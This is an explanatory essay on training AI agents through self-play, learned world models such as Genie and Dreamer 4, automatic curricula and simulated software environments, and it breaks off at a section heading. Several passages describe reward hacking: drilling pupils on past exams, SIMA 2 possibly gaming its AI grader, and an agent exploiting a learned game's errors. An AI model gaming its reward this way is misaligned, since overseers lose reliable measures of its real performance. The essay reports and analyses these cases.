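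Knowledge spreads backward from checkmate, much as it spread back from the goal one square at a time in the corridor. The network first learns to judge positions near the end of the game, which makes the search reliable a few moves earlier. The network can then learn to judge those earlier positions, and so on.

For chess, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips played 44 million games in nine hours, while another 64 trained the network over 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. A person playing one game an hour around the clock would need about 5,000 years to play as many.

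AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. In a match of 100 games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, as ChessBase's *The future is here* reported. A year later, Silver and colleagues published a longer test:

| Game | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses in 1,000 games |
| Shogi | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | Won 91.2% of games |
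| Go | AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier self-taught program | Won 61% of games |

AlphaZero also examined far fewer positions than Stockfish, about 60,000 a second against 60 million. The comparison is a little unfair, because a neural network does much more computation on each position and AlphaZero ran its network on specialized chips.

These results show that AlphaZero was much better than any human, but not that it was near-perfect. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play. If so, AlphaZero made at least one serious mistake in each of the six games it lost.

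*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with showing for the first time that a program can be both general and strong. The method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play shogi. Silver and colleagues admitted in 2018 that systems with great skill at one task often fail when the task changes slightly.

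### Why the feedback never runs out

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves, and decide when the game is over and who won. Applying the rules gives exact answers and takes very little computation. A chess program can therefore play as many games as the available computing power allows, and every result is correct, even if both players are far better than any human judge.

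Unlike feedback from a simulator, a human teacher's feedback is expensive and becomes less reliable as the pupil improves. A grandmaster can correct a beginner's moves, but she can't tell AlphaZero which of its two top-ranked moves is stronger. The rules of the game don't directly determine this either, but a program can use them to play a few thousand games from the position after each move and count the wins.

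Self-play also keeps the difficulty right. A player learns little from games against someone much stronger or much weaker, because the result is almost always the same. AlphaZero plays against itself, so its opponent is always equally strong, and the results stay informative from its first games, when it plays randomly, to its last.

One weakness of this feedback is that it applies to whole games. A player can win after several bad moves, and the training then counts the positions that followed those moves as winning. Such errors largely cancel out over millions of games, which is one reason the method needs so many games.

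### A program that learned its own model

Most problems have no exact rulebook to put inside the search. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, replaces the rulebook with a world model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three parts of MuZero's network. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. The second takes this list and an imagined move, and predicts the reward and the next list. The third takes a list and, like AlphaZero's network, outputs move probabilities and a value. The search runs entirely on these lists.

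To train the model, the program takes a stretch of a real game, feeds in the moves the player made, and compares the model's predictions for the next five steps with the record. The numbers only have to predict rewards, good moves and results, so they don't have to describe the board and can leave out everything else. A model of the corridor, for example, could keep the distance to the goal and omit the colour of the walls.

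MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari video games, a standard test for learning programs, it beat the previous best method on 42. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger with more thinking time, even at about 100 times the amount used in training, and it gained as much as a program with the true rules. In the Atari games, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that extra planning helped less there because the learned model was less accurate.

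MuZero used its model only to choose moves, although some accounts give the impression that it learned inside that model. It made the moves in the real game, which supplied the true next screen and score. A version that needed less data used 200 million frames of each Atari game, or about 39 days of continuous play at normal speed. That much play is easy to generate when the game is itself a program, but a robot would need 39 days of real movement unless somebody built a simulator and accepted its errors.

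### AlphaStar began with people

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. DeepMind (2019) first trained AlphaStar, its program for the game, to imitate anonymised human games. After this training alone, AlphaStar beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games, which put it at about the level of a human player in the middle "gold" rank.

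DeepMind then trained copies of AlphaStar against one another in a league, and kept adding new copies that branched off with new strategies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the paper on the final version, reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. However, AlphaStar did not surpass people as clearly as AlphaZero had.

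The climb from gold to the top 0.2% supports Silver and Sutton, because imitating human games had left the program well short of that level. But the human games were probably important. A program that gives random commands in StarCraft will hardly ever build a working economy, let alone an army, so it has few successes to learn from. An agent that starts at the far end of a very long corridor and gets no reward before the goal has much the same problem. Learning from random play is easier in chess, because even random games sometimes end in checkmate.

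AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics, followed the same pattern. Silver and Sutton report that it started with about 100,000 proofs that people had written in a formal language and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The human proofs were about a thousandth of the total, and nobody knows how well AlphaProof would have done without them.

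### A learning rule that nobody wrote

In all these programs, people wrote the *learning rule*, the instructions for changing the network after each experience. The corridor example also had one, for updating its table of estimates. Researchers took decades to develop such rules. Could a program find a better one? *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) still called it an open question whether a program could replace basic ideas such as the estimate of future reward.

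Five years later, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) published a rule of this kind in the *Nature* paper *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Their method has two loops. In the inner loop, a population of agents learns to play many games, and the rule determines how each agent changes its policy after each stretch of play. In the outer loop, the computer changes the rule so that agents using it collect more reward.

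The rule also controls what the agents learn to predict. In the corridor, the agent predicts total future reward because people chose that target. Oh and colleagues left some of the predictions without a fixed meaning and let the outer loop determine how they were used. They found that some of these predictions anticipated large rewards, while others anticipated how uncertain the agent's policy would soon be.

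The first version, Disco57, is named after the 57 Atari games on which it was developed. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its Atari score as 13.86, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The score averages the middle half of the results, so a few games with enormous scores can't dominate it. Disco57 scored higher than any learning rule that people had designed, including MuZero's.

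A rule could do this well on Atari just by being tailored to Atari, so the more important test is on games that weren't used to develop it. Disco57 also worked on ProcGen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels, on the survival game Crafter, and on the complicated dungeon game NetHack. The rule transfers a better way to learn, not skill at Atari, so an agent that uses it in NetHack still starts with no knowledge of the game.

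Oh and colleagues then repeated the search with a more varied set of 103 environments and found a stronger rule than Disco57, called Disco103. If this continues, people could improve learning methods by adding simulated worlds and computing power, much as they have improved language models by adding text. Worlds that AI systems generate themselves would then have a clear use too. But this comparison shows only that more environments helped once, and is little evidence of how long the gains would last.

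Among the results from simulated games, this one bears most directly on claim C, that simulation speeds up the development of better AI. Agents in simulated worlds produced a better learning method than the experts had. This isn't yet recursive self-improvement, because people chose the games, designed the outer loop and wrote the learning method it ran on. Skill at learning video games is also different from skill at AI research, most of which now concerns language models. Oh and colleagues say only that automated methods "may, in the future" lead the design of such learning algorithms.

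### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company based on this argument. It wants to build what it calls a "superlearner", which Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)* describes as an AI that develops new knowledge by trial and error without first working through billions of examples. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* quotes a *Wired* interview in which Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided an incredible shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel.

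In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls it the largest seed round, or first major investment, that any European company has received. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power. In September it hired six senior people and gave them the title of cofounder, although none had founded it. Four came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked on AlphaStar, including Junhyuk Oh, the *Nature* paper's lead author, who will run the company's reinforcement learning.

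The money and the staff show that well-informed people take the idea seriously, not that it works. Folha de Pernambuco reports that the company operates in secrecy, and Silver has declined to describe the simulations in which its agents would learn. This matters because the quality of the simulations will probably decide whether the plan succeeds. News coverage so far has been about funding, computers and hires rather than results, so outsiders have little to judge the plan by except the earlier work on games.

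### Most of life has no score

A marriage, a school or a foreign policy lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of a chess game. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this difficulty, and write that the programs of what they call the "era of simulation" never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended problems without them.

Silver and Sutton answer that the world is full of things an agent could use as a score, such as exam results, profits, energy use and hours of sleep. If a user asked for help in getting fit, a neural network might turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust that reward if the user was unhappy with the results. People would still judge the agent's actions, but by what happened rather than by what they expected to happen. In Silver and Sutton's example, somebody who eats a cake knows whether it is good, while an expert who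 has only read the recipe has to guess.

Learning from real-world results is better than asking experts for their opinion, but it gives up most of what made AlphaZero possible. For a teaching program that learns from exam results, a million pupils each sitting one exam a month would take 44 months to produce as many results as AlphaZero got from chess games in nine hours. Many effects take much longer to appear. A health assistant can't wait forty years to find out whether its advice prevented a heart attack, so its reward still has to depend on human judgement about what prevents one. Silver and Sutton see an advantage in this slowness, which they suggest could act as "a natural brake" on AI that improves itself. Real drug trials, for example, take time however clever the designer is.

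The scores are also only proxies for what people want. A program rewarded for exam results may drill its pupils on past exam papers, which is an example of reward hacking. Silver and Sutton reply that people could notice the problem and gradually correct the reward, as employers do when staff game a target. They concede that this doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Correction works best when people can see and reverse the damage.

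A simulated school could restore the speed by holding 44 million exams in an afternoon, but its designers would have to know how real children learn, and if they knew that well enough they would have little need for the program. The argument from games therefore applies best to fields such as mathematics and much of programming, where people can write down the rules or at least check a result quickly and exactly. Teaching, medicine and politics mostly lack such rules and checks.

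### Is human data a dead end?

Language models have advanced quickly since the essay appeared, but developers still begin by training them to imitate enormous amounts of human writing. They then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* notes that reinforcement learning was used to build both AlphaGo and the newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer.

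Silver and Sutton say in their essay that imitation alone won't be enough, and the success of reinforcement learning supports that. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose researchers reported that their model developed advanced ways of solving problems when they merely rewarded it for success. But these models don't support the idea of doing without human data altogether, which is closer to Ineffable's plan, because their learning from experience has built on human data.

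The foundation helps because an agent that starts with it finds correct answers often enough to learn from them. Suppose a problem has a 20-word answer, and an agent chooses each word at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about $10^{94}$ possible answers. Even if a trillion trillion of them were correct, the agent would find one only once in $10^{70}$ attempts, so in practice it would never receive a reward to learn from. A language model that has read a great deal might get the answer right once in a thousand attempts. In 10,000 attempts it would receive about ten rewards, and reinforcement learning can build on those.

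A defender of the superlearner can reply that starting from human data may later limit a model, because it explores near human ideas and may never try a method that no human would consider. Go provides some evidence for this. The original AlphaGo started from human games, while AlphaZero started from random play and, after 30 hours of training, overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. But AlphaZero also had a better design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human data. The result may also not carry over to StarCraft or mathematics, because a random player can finish a game of Go and find out who won, while random play in StarCraft or random writing in mathematics doesn't get that far.

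Researchers remain divided. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that some people at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect language models to go a long way. A superlearner that began with nothing would have to rediscover in simulation much of what people have already written down, including language if it is to talk to anyone. Its advantage would have to come later, on problems where human ideas are wrong or missing. To solve those problems, it would need a simulation that is accurate about things people don't yet understand.

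## Training in worlds that AI generates

A program that learns by playing itself gets better opponents over time, but the game stays the same. AlphaZero, trained on chess, would still only play chess however long it trained. Clune (2019) argues in *AI-GAs* that no amount of self-play in Go or virtual football will produce an agent that can drive, write poetry or do science, because those games don't require these skills. On this view, the environment has to expand as the agent improves. Nobody could write enough environments by hand, so AI would have to make them.

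### An algorithm that produces AI

Jeff Clune was working at Uber's AI laboratory and the University of Wyoming when he proposed what he calls an *AI-generating algorithm*. Most researchers, he says, follow a manual approach. They discover the components of intelligence one at a time, and eventually somebody will have to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. Clune expects learning to do this better. In computer vision, researchers spent decades designing detectors for edges and textures, and from about 2012 networks that learned their own detectors overtook them. He thinks the same will happen to the machinery of AI itself, in three parts:

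- **Architectures.** An algorithm searches for the best way to wire a neural network.
- **Learning rules.** An algorithm searches for the best way to change the network after each experience. The rules that Oh and colleagues discovered in 2025 belong here.
- **Environments.** An algorithm generates the worlds and tasks in which the agent learns. Clune considers this the hardest part, and in 2019 hardly anyone had studied it.

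Rewarding the environment generator for worlds that make agents more intelligent would require the same measure of intelligence that artificial evolution lacks. Clune borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which breeding bacteria for their results in IQ tests would get nowhere because every bacterium scores zero. Pursuing a higher score can also lead away from the solution. An inventor who wanted to heat food faster would have worked on stoves, but the microwave oven came out of research on radar.

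Clune therefore prefers a generator that has no final goal and keeps producing new problems along with agents that can solve them. He expects general intelligence to appear eventually as the solution to one of these problems.

He and his colleagues had already built a small version called POET. It starts with one easy obstacle course and one simulated walking robot. When the robot does well enough, POET copies the course and changes it slightly, such as by widening a gap or making a tree stump taller. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the existing robots, then pairs it with a copy of the robot that does best on it. Robots also move between the older courses, so a robot stuck with a clumsy way of walking can lose its place to one that learned a better way elsewhere.

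POET can vary the hills, gaps and stumps, but it can't create a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess. Clune calls a way of describing environments *Darwin-complete* if it can express any possible learning environment, by analogy with a Turing-complete computer, which can run any program. He suggested that a large enough neural network could do this by generating whatever the agent sees, hears and feels. Useful worlds would still be hard to find, because almost all settings of such a network would produce noise, and Clune admits that the space may be too large to search.

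Clune calls the whole programme "a bet on learning in simulated worlds". His unusual answer to claim B, that simulated ability must carry over to the real world, is that a truly general AI would learn quickly from little data, so people could put it into a robot and let it learn how the real world works. Only the ability to learn would have to transfer, not any particular skill. This is a much weaker requirement, but it still has to be met, because an agent's way of learning can also depend on the worlds in which it developed. Clune suggests restricting the generator to worlds with realistic physics, or giving it access to the internet, so that the results are relevant to people.

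### New, but not too new to learn from

"Keeps producing new problems" needs a more exact meaning, since a machine that prints random digits also produces something new every time. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, supply one. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another and tries to predict what comes later. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's average error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items. The system is *novel* if, however much the observer has seen, more surprising items always lie further ahead:

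$$\text{for all } T>t \text{ there is a } T'>T \text{ with } \ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T)$$

It is *learnable* if seeing more items always makes a given later item easier to predict:

$$\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T) \quad \text{whenever } t < t' < T$$

An *open-ended* system is both novel and learnable. One example is a series of puzzles in which each needs all the earlier tricks and one new one. An observer who has seen $t$ puzzles lacks $T-t$ of the tricks in puzzle $T$, so we can set the observer's error on that puzzle to $\ell(t,T) = T-t$. This error is larger for later puzzles and shrinks as the observer sees more of them, so the series is open-ended.

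A television showing random noise fails the test. The observer soon learns that it is noise, and after that, later pictures are no more surprising than earlier ones. If the television keeps switching between unrelated channels, each channel is new, but the earlier ones don't help the observer predict it, so the sequence isn't learnable.

Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn anything from it. Successive versions of AlphaGo were open-ended for human players, who could improve by studying one version's games and still find new ideas in the next, although all of AlphaGo's discoveries were about Go.

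Hughes and colleagues argue from this definition that superhuman AI has to be open-ended. Such an AI would by definition do a wide range of things better than any human, including making discoveries. A model trained on a fixed dataset can't keep surprising an observer who has learned what the dataset contains. A superhuman AI therefore has to learn from its own experiments, as Silver and Sutton also argue.

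Part of this argument is convincing. Libraries contain the results of discoveries but seldom the wrong turns and failed experiments along the way, so it is hard to learn from them how to discover things. But "essential" is too strong. A system that did every existing job better than any person, and then stopped having new ideas, would still be superhuman in the ordinary sense. So would a system whose ideas were too difficult for people to learn from, although it would not be open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues regard that as a reason not to build such a system, since people couldn't supervise what they didn't understand. Open-endedness for humans is therefore a condition for useful and safe superhuman AI more than for superhuman AI as such.

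### Choosing tasks at the edge of ability

In practice, researchers use a program called an *automatic curriculum* to find tasks that the agent can't yet do but could soon learn. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes the best-known example of this approach, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA).

AdA operates in XLand, a three-dimensional world of ramps, walls and coloured objects. A program generates each task by combining a landscape, a goal and some rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The task may hide some of the rules, so AdA has to experiment. It gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds each. It remembers the earlier attempts, but its network's connections stay fixed throughout. Training therefore improves AdA's ability to work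 out an unfamiliar task.

The team generated 25 billion tasks in advance, most of them too easy or too hard to teach AdA anything. To find the useful ones, the curriculum relies on regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. Three invented tasks show why:

| Task | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the ball in front of you | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
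| Reach a platform with no way up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Make a purple cube, with the rule hidden | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Easy tasks and impossible tasks both have low regret, so a curriculum that selects for high regret excludes both and leaves tasks the agent can learn from.

Nobody knows the best possible return for most XLand tasks, so the program estimates regret from signs such as the errors in AdA's predictions about a task. It keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimates. Part of the time, AdA trains on a task from the archive. The rest of the time, the program draws a new task and tests AdA on it. If the new task's estimate is higher than the lowest in the archive, it replaces the task with the lowest estimate. As AdA masters a task, the regret falls and the task drops out of the archive. The tasks became more complex as AdA improved, although the program had no instruction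 to make them harder.

The final agent had trained on more than a century's worth of play. The team tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, and it did better with more attempts on more than 80% of them. On 30 tasks designed by people, it improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players did, although the players complained of lag, which may have held them back. Agents that trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse than agents with a curriculum.

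In two-player games, a curriculum also has to choose the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, which keeps a separate list of high-regret levels for each opponent, because the level and the opponent that are each hardest on average may not make the hardest pair. In its racing game, the tracks had more and more sharp turns as training went on.

AdA couldn't solve a task that required pushing one object with another, though people could. Such situations almost never occur in XLand. Hughes and colleagues judge that AdA's training stopped producing new abilities after about a month because both the task space and the network were too limited. The curriculum could pick the best of 25 billion tasks, but all of them were built from the same set of shapes, colours and rules that people had designed.

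### How an action becomes the next frame

Genie, a series of world models from Google DeepMind, has no such written vocabulary. The user types "a candy store" or supplies a picture, and Genie generates a place to walk around in.

An ordinary video game stores a list of objects and their positions. When the player presses a key, the program updates the list according to rules and draws the result. Genie instead uses a neural network to predict the next frame from the frames so far and the latest key press, without keeping a list of objects. It adds the predicted frame to the history and then predicts another. It has learned from video that walls slide past when a person walks forward and that splashes follow when something drops into water. Genie has to predict the whole picture, whereas MuZero's world model only had to predict rewards, good moves and results.

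When a player in an ordinary game turns away from a door and back again, the door is still there because it is on the game's list of objects. In Genie, it is there only if the network correctly uses the earlier frames that showed it. Genie 2 could do this for 10 to 20 seconds. Genie 3 appeared in August 2025 and produces 24 frames a second at 720p, with worlds that stay consistent for a few minutes, according to The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts* (2025).

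It is hard to extend this to hours. Suppose each new frame has a one in 1,000 chance of introducing a lasting mistake, such as a missing door. One minute has 1,440 frames, so the chance of getting through it without a mistake is

$$0.999^{1440} \approx 0.24$$

and for three minutes it is about 1%. To have a 90% chance of a flawless hour, the network could afford only about one mistake in 820,000 frames. Real mistakes aren't independent like this, and many do no harm, but the example shows why a small improvement in each frame doesn't buy much time.

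Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It generates speech and other sounds along with the picture, and users can change the weather or add a character by typing while the world runs. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before. But three weeks later, Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) reported that Google's page listed about one minute of continuous control for Genie 4, while Google had extended Genie 3's public sessions from 60 seconds to as much as three minutes. Genie 4 seems more realistic, but for now Genie 3 runs longer. Google also acknowledges that objects in Genie 4 can drift or change appearance, and that complex physical interactions remain a research problem.

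The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* says that two minutes is short for a long training run. This is a problem mainly for teaching an agent to do things that take a person a day, because a long run can consist of millions of short episodes. AdA's attempts, for example, lasted 40 seconds at most.

Genie 4 also works with language models that could help run a curriculum. Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the scene, splits a task into steps and checks whether each one has succeeded, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026). In a robotics experiment, another Gemini model passed the steps to Genie 4 as text, and Genie 4 showed a humanoid robot playing checkers. It isn't clear how much a robot could learn from this, because a world model given the text "the robot picks up the piece" may show a successful grip even if a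 real robot's fingers couldn't manage it.

### SIMA 2 sets its own homework

DeepMind has already trained an agent inside Genie 3. The agent, SIMA 2, is a version of Gemini that plays video games as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, trained it first on recordings of people playing and then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check. In the games it trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human players. The game training was necessary, since a standard Gemini Pro model succeeded at only 7% of the tasks.

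The team then tried to make SIMA 2 improve without any more human play, in a loop with four steps:

1. A Gemini model looks at the current scene and sets a task that seems achievable.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. It sees only the screen, not the game's internal data.
4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the loop starts again.

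The task setter can also look at the scores and set more practice where the agent is weak.

They ran the loop in ASKA, a Viking village-building game that SIMA 2 had never played. People new to the game succeeded at only about a third of a sample of tasks on their first try. The first experiment used a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 began with passing scores on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. In a second experiment, Gemini also chose the tasks. The resulting agent got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2, and built a shelter within an hour while a person told it what to do next.

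The agent practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. The team then tested it in natural landscapes it hadn't practised in, on tasks such as finding a red mushroom. It beat the original agent on most of those tasks too.

This is the first working example of Clune's idea at any scale, and Clune is on the team. *SIMA 2* says that Genie has achieved the universal world model he called for. That goes too far, because a Darwin-complete generator would have to be able to produce a mathematics lesson, and Genie's worlds last a few minutes and can't reliably display written text.

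The tests have other limits. SIMA 2 trained on the same score that rose, and a Gemini model assigned that score. The team had adjusted this grader to agree with human judgements on a small set of videos, but an agent that trains against a grader for many rounds may learn to get high scores without doing the tasks better, in ways those videos didn't cover. The comparison with experienced players used the same grader. Building the shelter is better evidence, because the game itself determines whether there is a shelter. The Genie tasks mostly involved finding things and walking to them, and the same world model generated both the cities and the "new" landscapes.

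Claim C is that simulation speeds up the making of better AI, but in this loop only SIMA 2 improves, while the task setter, the grader and Genie 3 stay as they were. A runaway process would need them to improve as well, and what SIMA 2 learns in games, such as how to light a campfire, doesn't help anyone build a better Gemini. Game training also seems to have weakened some of the abilities that would help. Before the self-improvement experiments, SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original model on a programming test, 15% lower in mathematics and 20% lower in science. The team considers these losses modest, which is fair for a game-playing agent, but a system meant to do AI research would need its scores in these subjects to rise.

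### Practising in a dream of Minecraft

SIMA 2 had done most of its learning in ordinary games before it entered Genie. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), is a purer case of training in a generated world. It learned to play Minecraft without interacting with the game during training.

The researchers trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing. Like Genie, it predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's action. The agent, Dreamer 4, first learned to imitate the recorded players and then practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The researchers then tested whether it could obtain a diamond in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 key presses and mouse movements. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do this after learning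 from recordings alone, though it succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step towards the diamond, in roughly three attempts out of ten.

Because the real Minecraft exists, the researchers could test whether skill learned in the world model carried over to the original game, and it did. SIMA 2's Genie results don't test this. The researchers also had a person try 16 ordinary tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall. The person completed 14, compared with five in the best of the earlier Minecraft models they tested. But Minecraft is made of blocks and has fixed rules, so 2,500 hours of film covers it far better than any amount of film covers a kitchen.

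### False physics

The main objection to learned worlds is that they repeat the gaps and errors of the video they are trained on. The blog post *The Eon of Simulation* points out that people film what interests them. YouTube has many football goals but little of the dull visual experience that shaped animal eyes and brains over millions of years, and there is even less data for touch and movement. A world model can therefore look perfect in the situations people like to film but be wrong elsewhere.

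For *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025), Saman Motamed, Laura Culp and colleagues filmed 66 physical events, including collisions, flowing liquids and magnets. They gave video generators the opening seconds of each event and compared the continuations with the real footage. A score of 100% means that a generated video matches the real one as well as a second take of the same event would. The best generator scored 29.5%. OpenAI's Sora made the most realistic-looking videos but scored only 10%, so a realistic look is little evidence of correct physics. These generators are older than Genie 3 and aren't interactive, and newer models may well do better. Google says that Genie 4 is better at collisions and aerodynamics, but the press reports of its launch give no figures.

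In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Bingyi Kang, Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether video generators learn physical laws. They trained the generators on simulated films of moving balls, where the correct motion is known exactly. The generators did very well with balls of the sizes and speeds they had seen, but their errors were at least ten times larger outside that range. Bigger networks and more data didn't fix this. The generators seemed to be copying the most similar training example instead of applying a rule.

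An agent in training will exploit errors like these if that raises its reward, as the evolved braking programs did. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber observed this in *World Models* (2018), when they trained an agent inside a learned copy of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that made the imaginary monsters stop firing. It survived for an average of about 2,090 time steps in the learned copy but 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random.

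### Variety instead of accuracy

Ha and Schmidhuber fixed the problem by making their copy more random rather than more accurate. The same movement no longer always had the same effect, so the trick stopped working. The agent then survived for only about 920 steps in the copy but about 1,090 in the real game. Too much randomness, however, made the results worse again.

Training in many different worlds is the best reply to the objection that an agent trained in an inaccurate world will learn that world's mistakes. If the agent practises in thousands of worlds that are inaccurate in different ways, exploiting any one mistake won't work in all of them, so it does better to find out how each new world works. Similarly, someone who has walked on ice, sand and carpet will test an unfamiliar floor before walking across it.

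Results from AdA support the reply. When its developers enlarged the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion, agents of the same size did better on new tasks, and the larger agents gained the most. They also found that adding tasks wasn't enough if all of them were simple, because bigger networks then had little to gain. But the new tasks came from the same generator as the old ones, so the result shows that variety helps within a family of worlds, not whether it helps outside that family.

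Clune and his colleagues trained one network to generate practice images that would teach another to read handwritten digits. The images looked nothing like digits to a human eye, yet the second network learned to read real digits from them four times faster than it did from real examples. The images clearly didn't need to be realistic. But the researchers had adjusted the first network according to how well networks trained on its images read real digits, so the method still depended on real data. Checking a generated world the same way would require measurements from the real situation it represents.

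Variety also doesn't correct errors that all the worlds share. The same network generates all of Genie's worlds, from candy stores to forests. If it incorrectly simulates how a full glass tips over, it will probably make the same mistake in every kitchen it generates, and an agent could practise in a million of them without discovering the error.

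## Training on simulated office and software work

A simulated office can avoid most of the errors of a world model because it can run the same software people use at work. The leading AI laboratories already train their language models on simulated computer work. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on it in the following year.

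### The parts of an RL environment

Developers call each simulated workplace an *RL environment*. It contains a sealed copy of some software, usually in a container, which is a package that holds everything a program needs and keeps it apart from other programs. The model also gets a task and a set of tools, which are the actions it may take. A grader then scores the result. These examples follow Barber and Denain:

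| Sealed copy | Task | Tools | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code repository with a bug in it | Fix the bug | Commands and a text editor | Runs the repository's tests |
| A clone of the Airbnb website | Find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates | Clicking and typing | Checks the answer |
| A clone of Excel | Make a pivot table of revenue by region | Spreadsheet functions | Compares the table with a reference solution |

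The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines these environments in the same terms as the corridor, but the state is now the contents of the files and the screen. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*, a framework for building these environments, has an interface of three commands: `reset()` restores the starting state, `step()` performs an action, and `state()` reports the current situation.

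### One coding task, from attempt to weight update

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but charges for delivery when an order is exactly £50. Somebody wrote `total > 50` in the code instead of `total >= 50`. One of the repository's 40 tests fails.

1. The environment restores the repository and gives the model the task.
2. The model writes a command that searches the code for "delivery". The environment runs it and returns the matching lines.
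3. The model edits a line and declares that it has finished.
4. The grader runs the 40 tests. If they all pass, the reward is 1, and otherwise it is 0.

The training program runs the task several times, each time with a fresh copy of the repository. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then compares the attempts with one another. It gives attempt $i$, with reward $R_i$, an *advantage* of

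$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

If two attempts out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The program adjusts the network's weights to make everything the model wrote in the passing attempts slightly more likely and everything it wrote in the failing ones slightly less likely. This also rewards any pointless steps in the passing attempts, but such errors should largely cancel out over many tasks, as they did in AlphaZero's chess games.

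When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2% to 3% of the time. At 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 73% ($1 - 0.98^{64}$). Once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, developers may replace it with a harder one.

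A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000 to make. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, though one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good replica of a complicated product such as Slack. Training a model on a task can cost more than making the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens (pieces of words) each, at $15 per million tokens. This comes to $480 for one training run, or $2,400 for five. The estimate depends heavily on the price of tokens, and it comes from a company that makes expensive tasks.

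### A vendor's case for copying software

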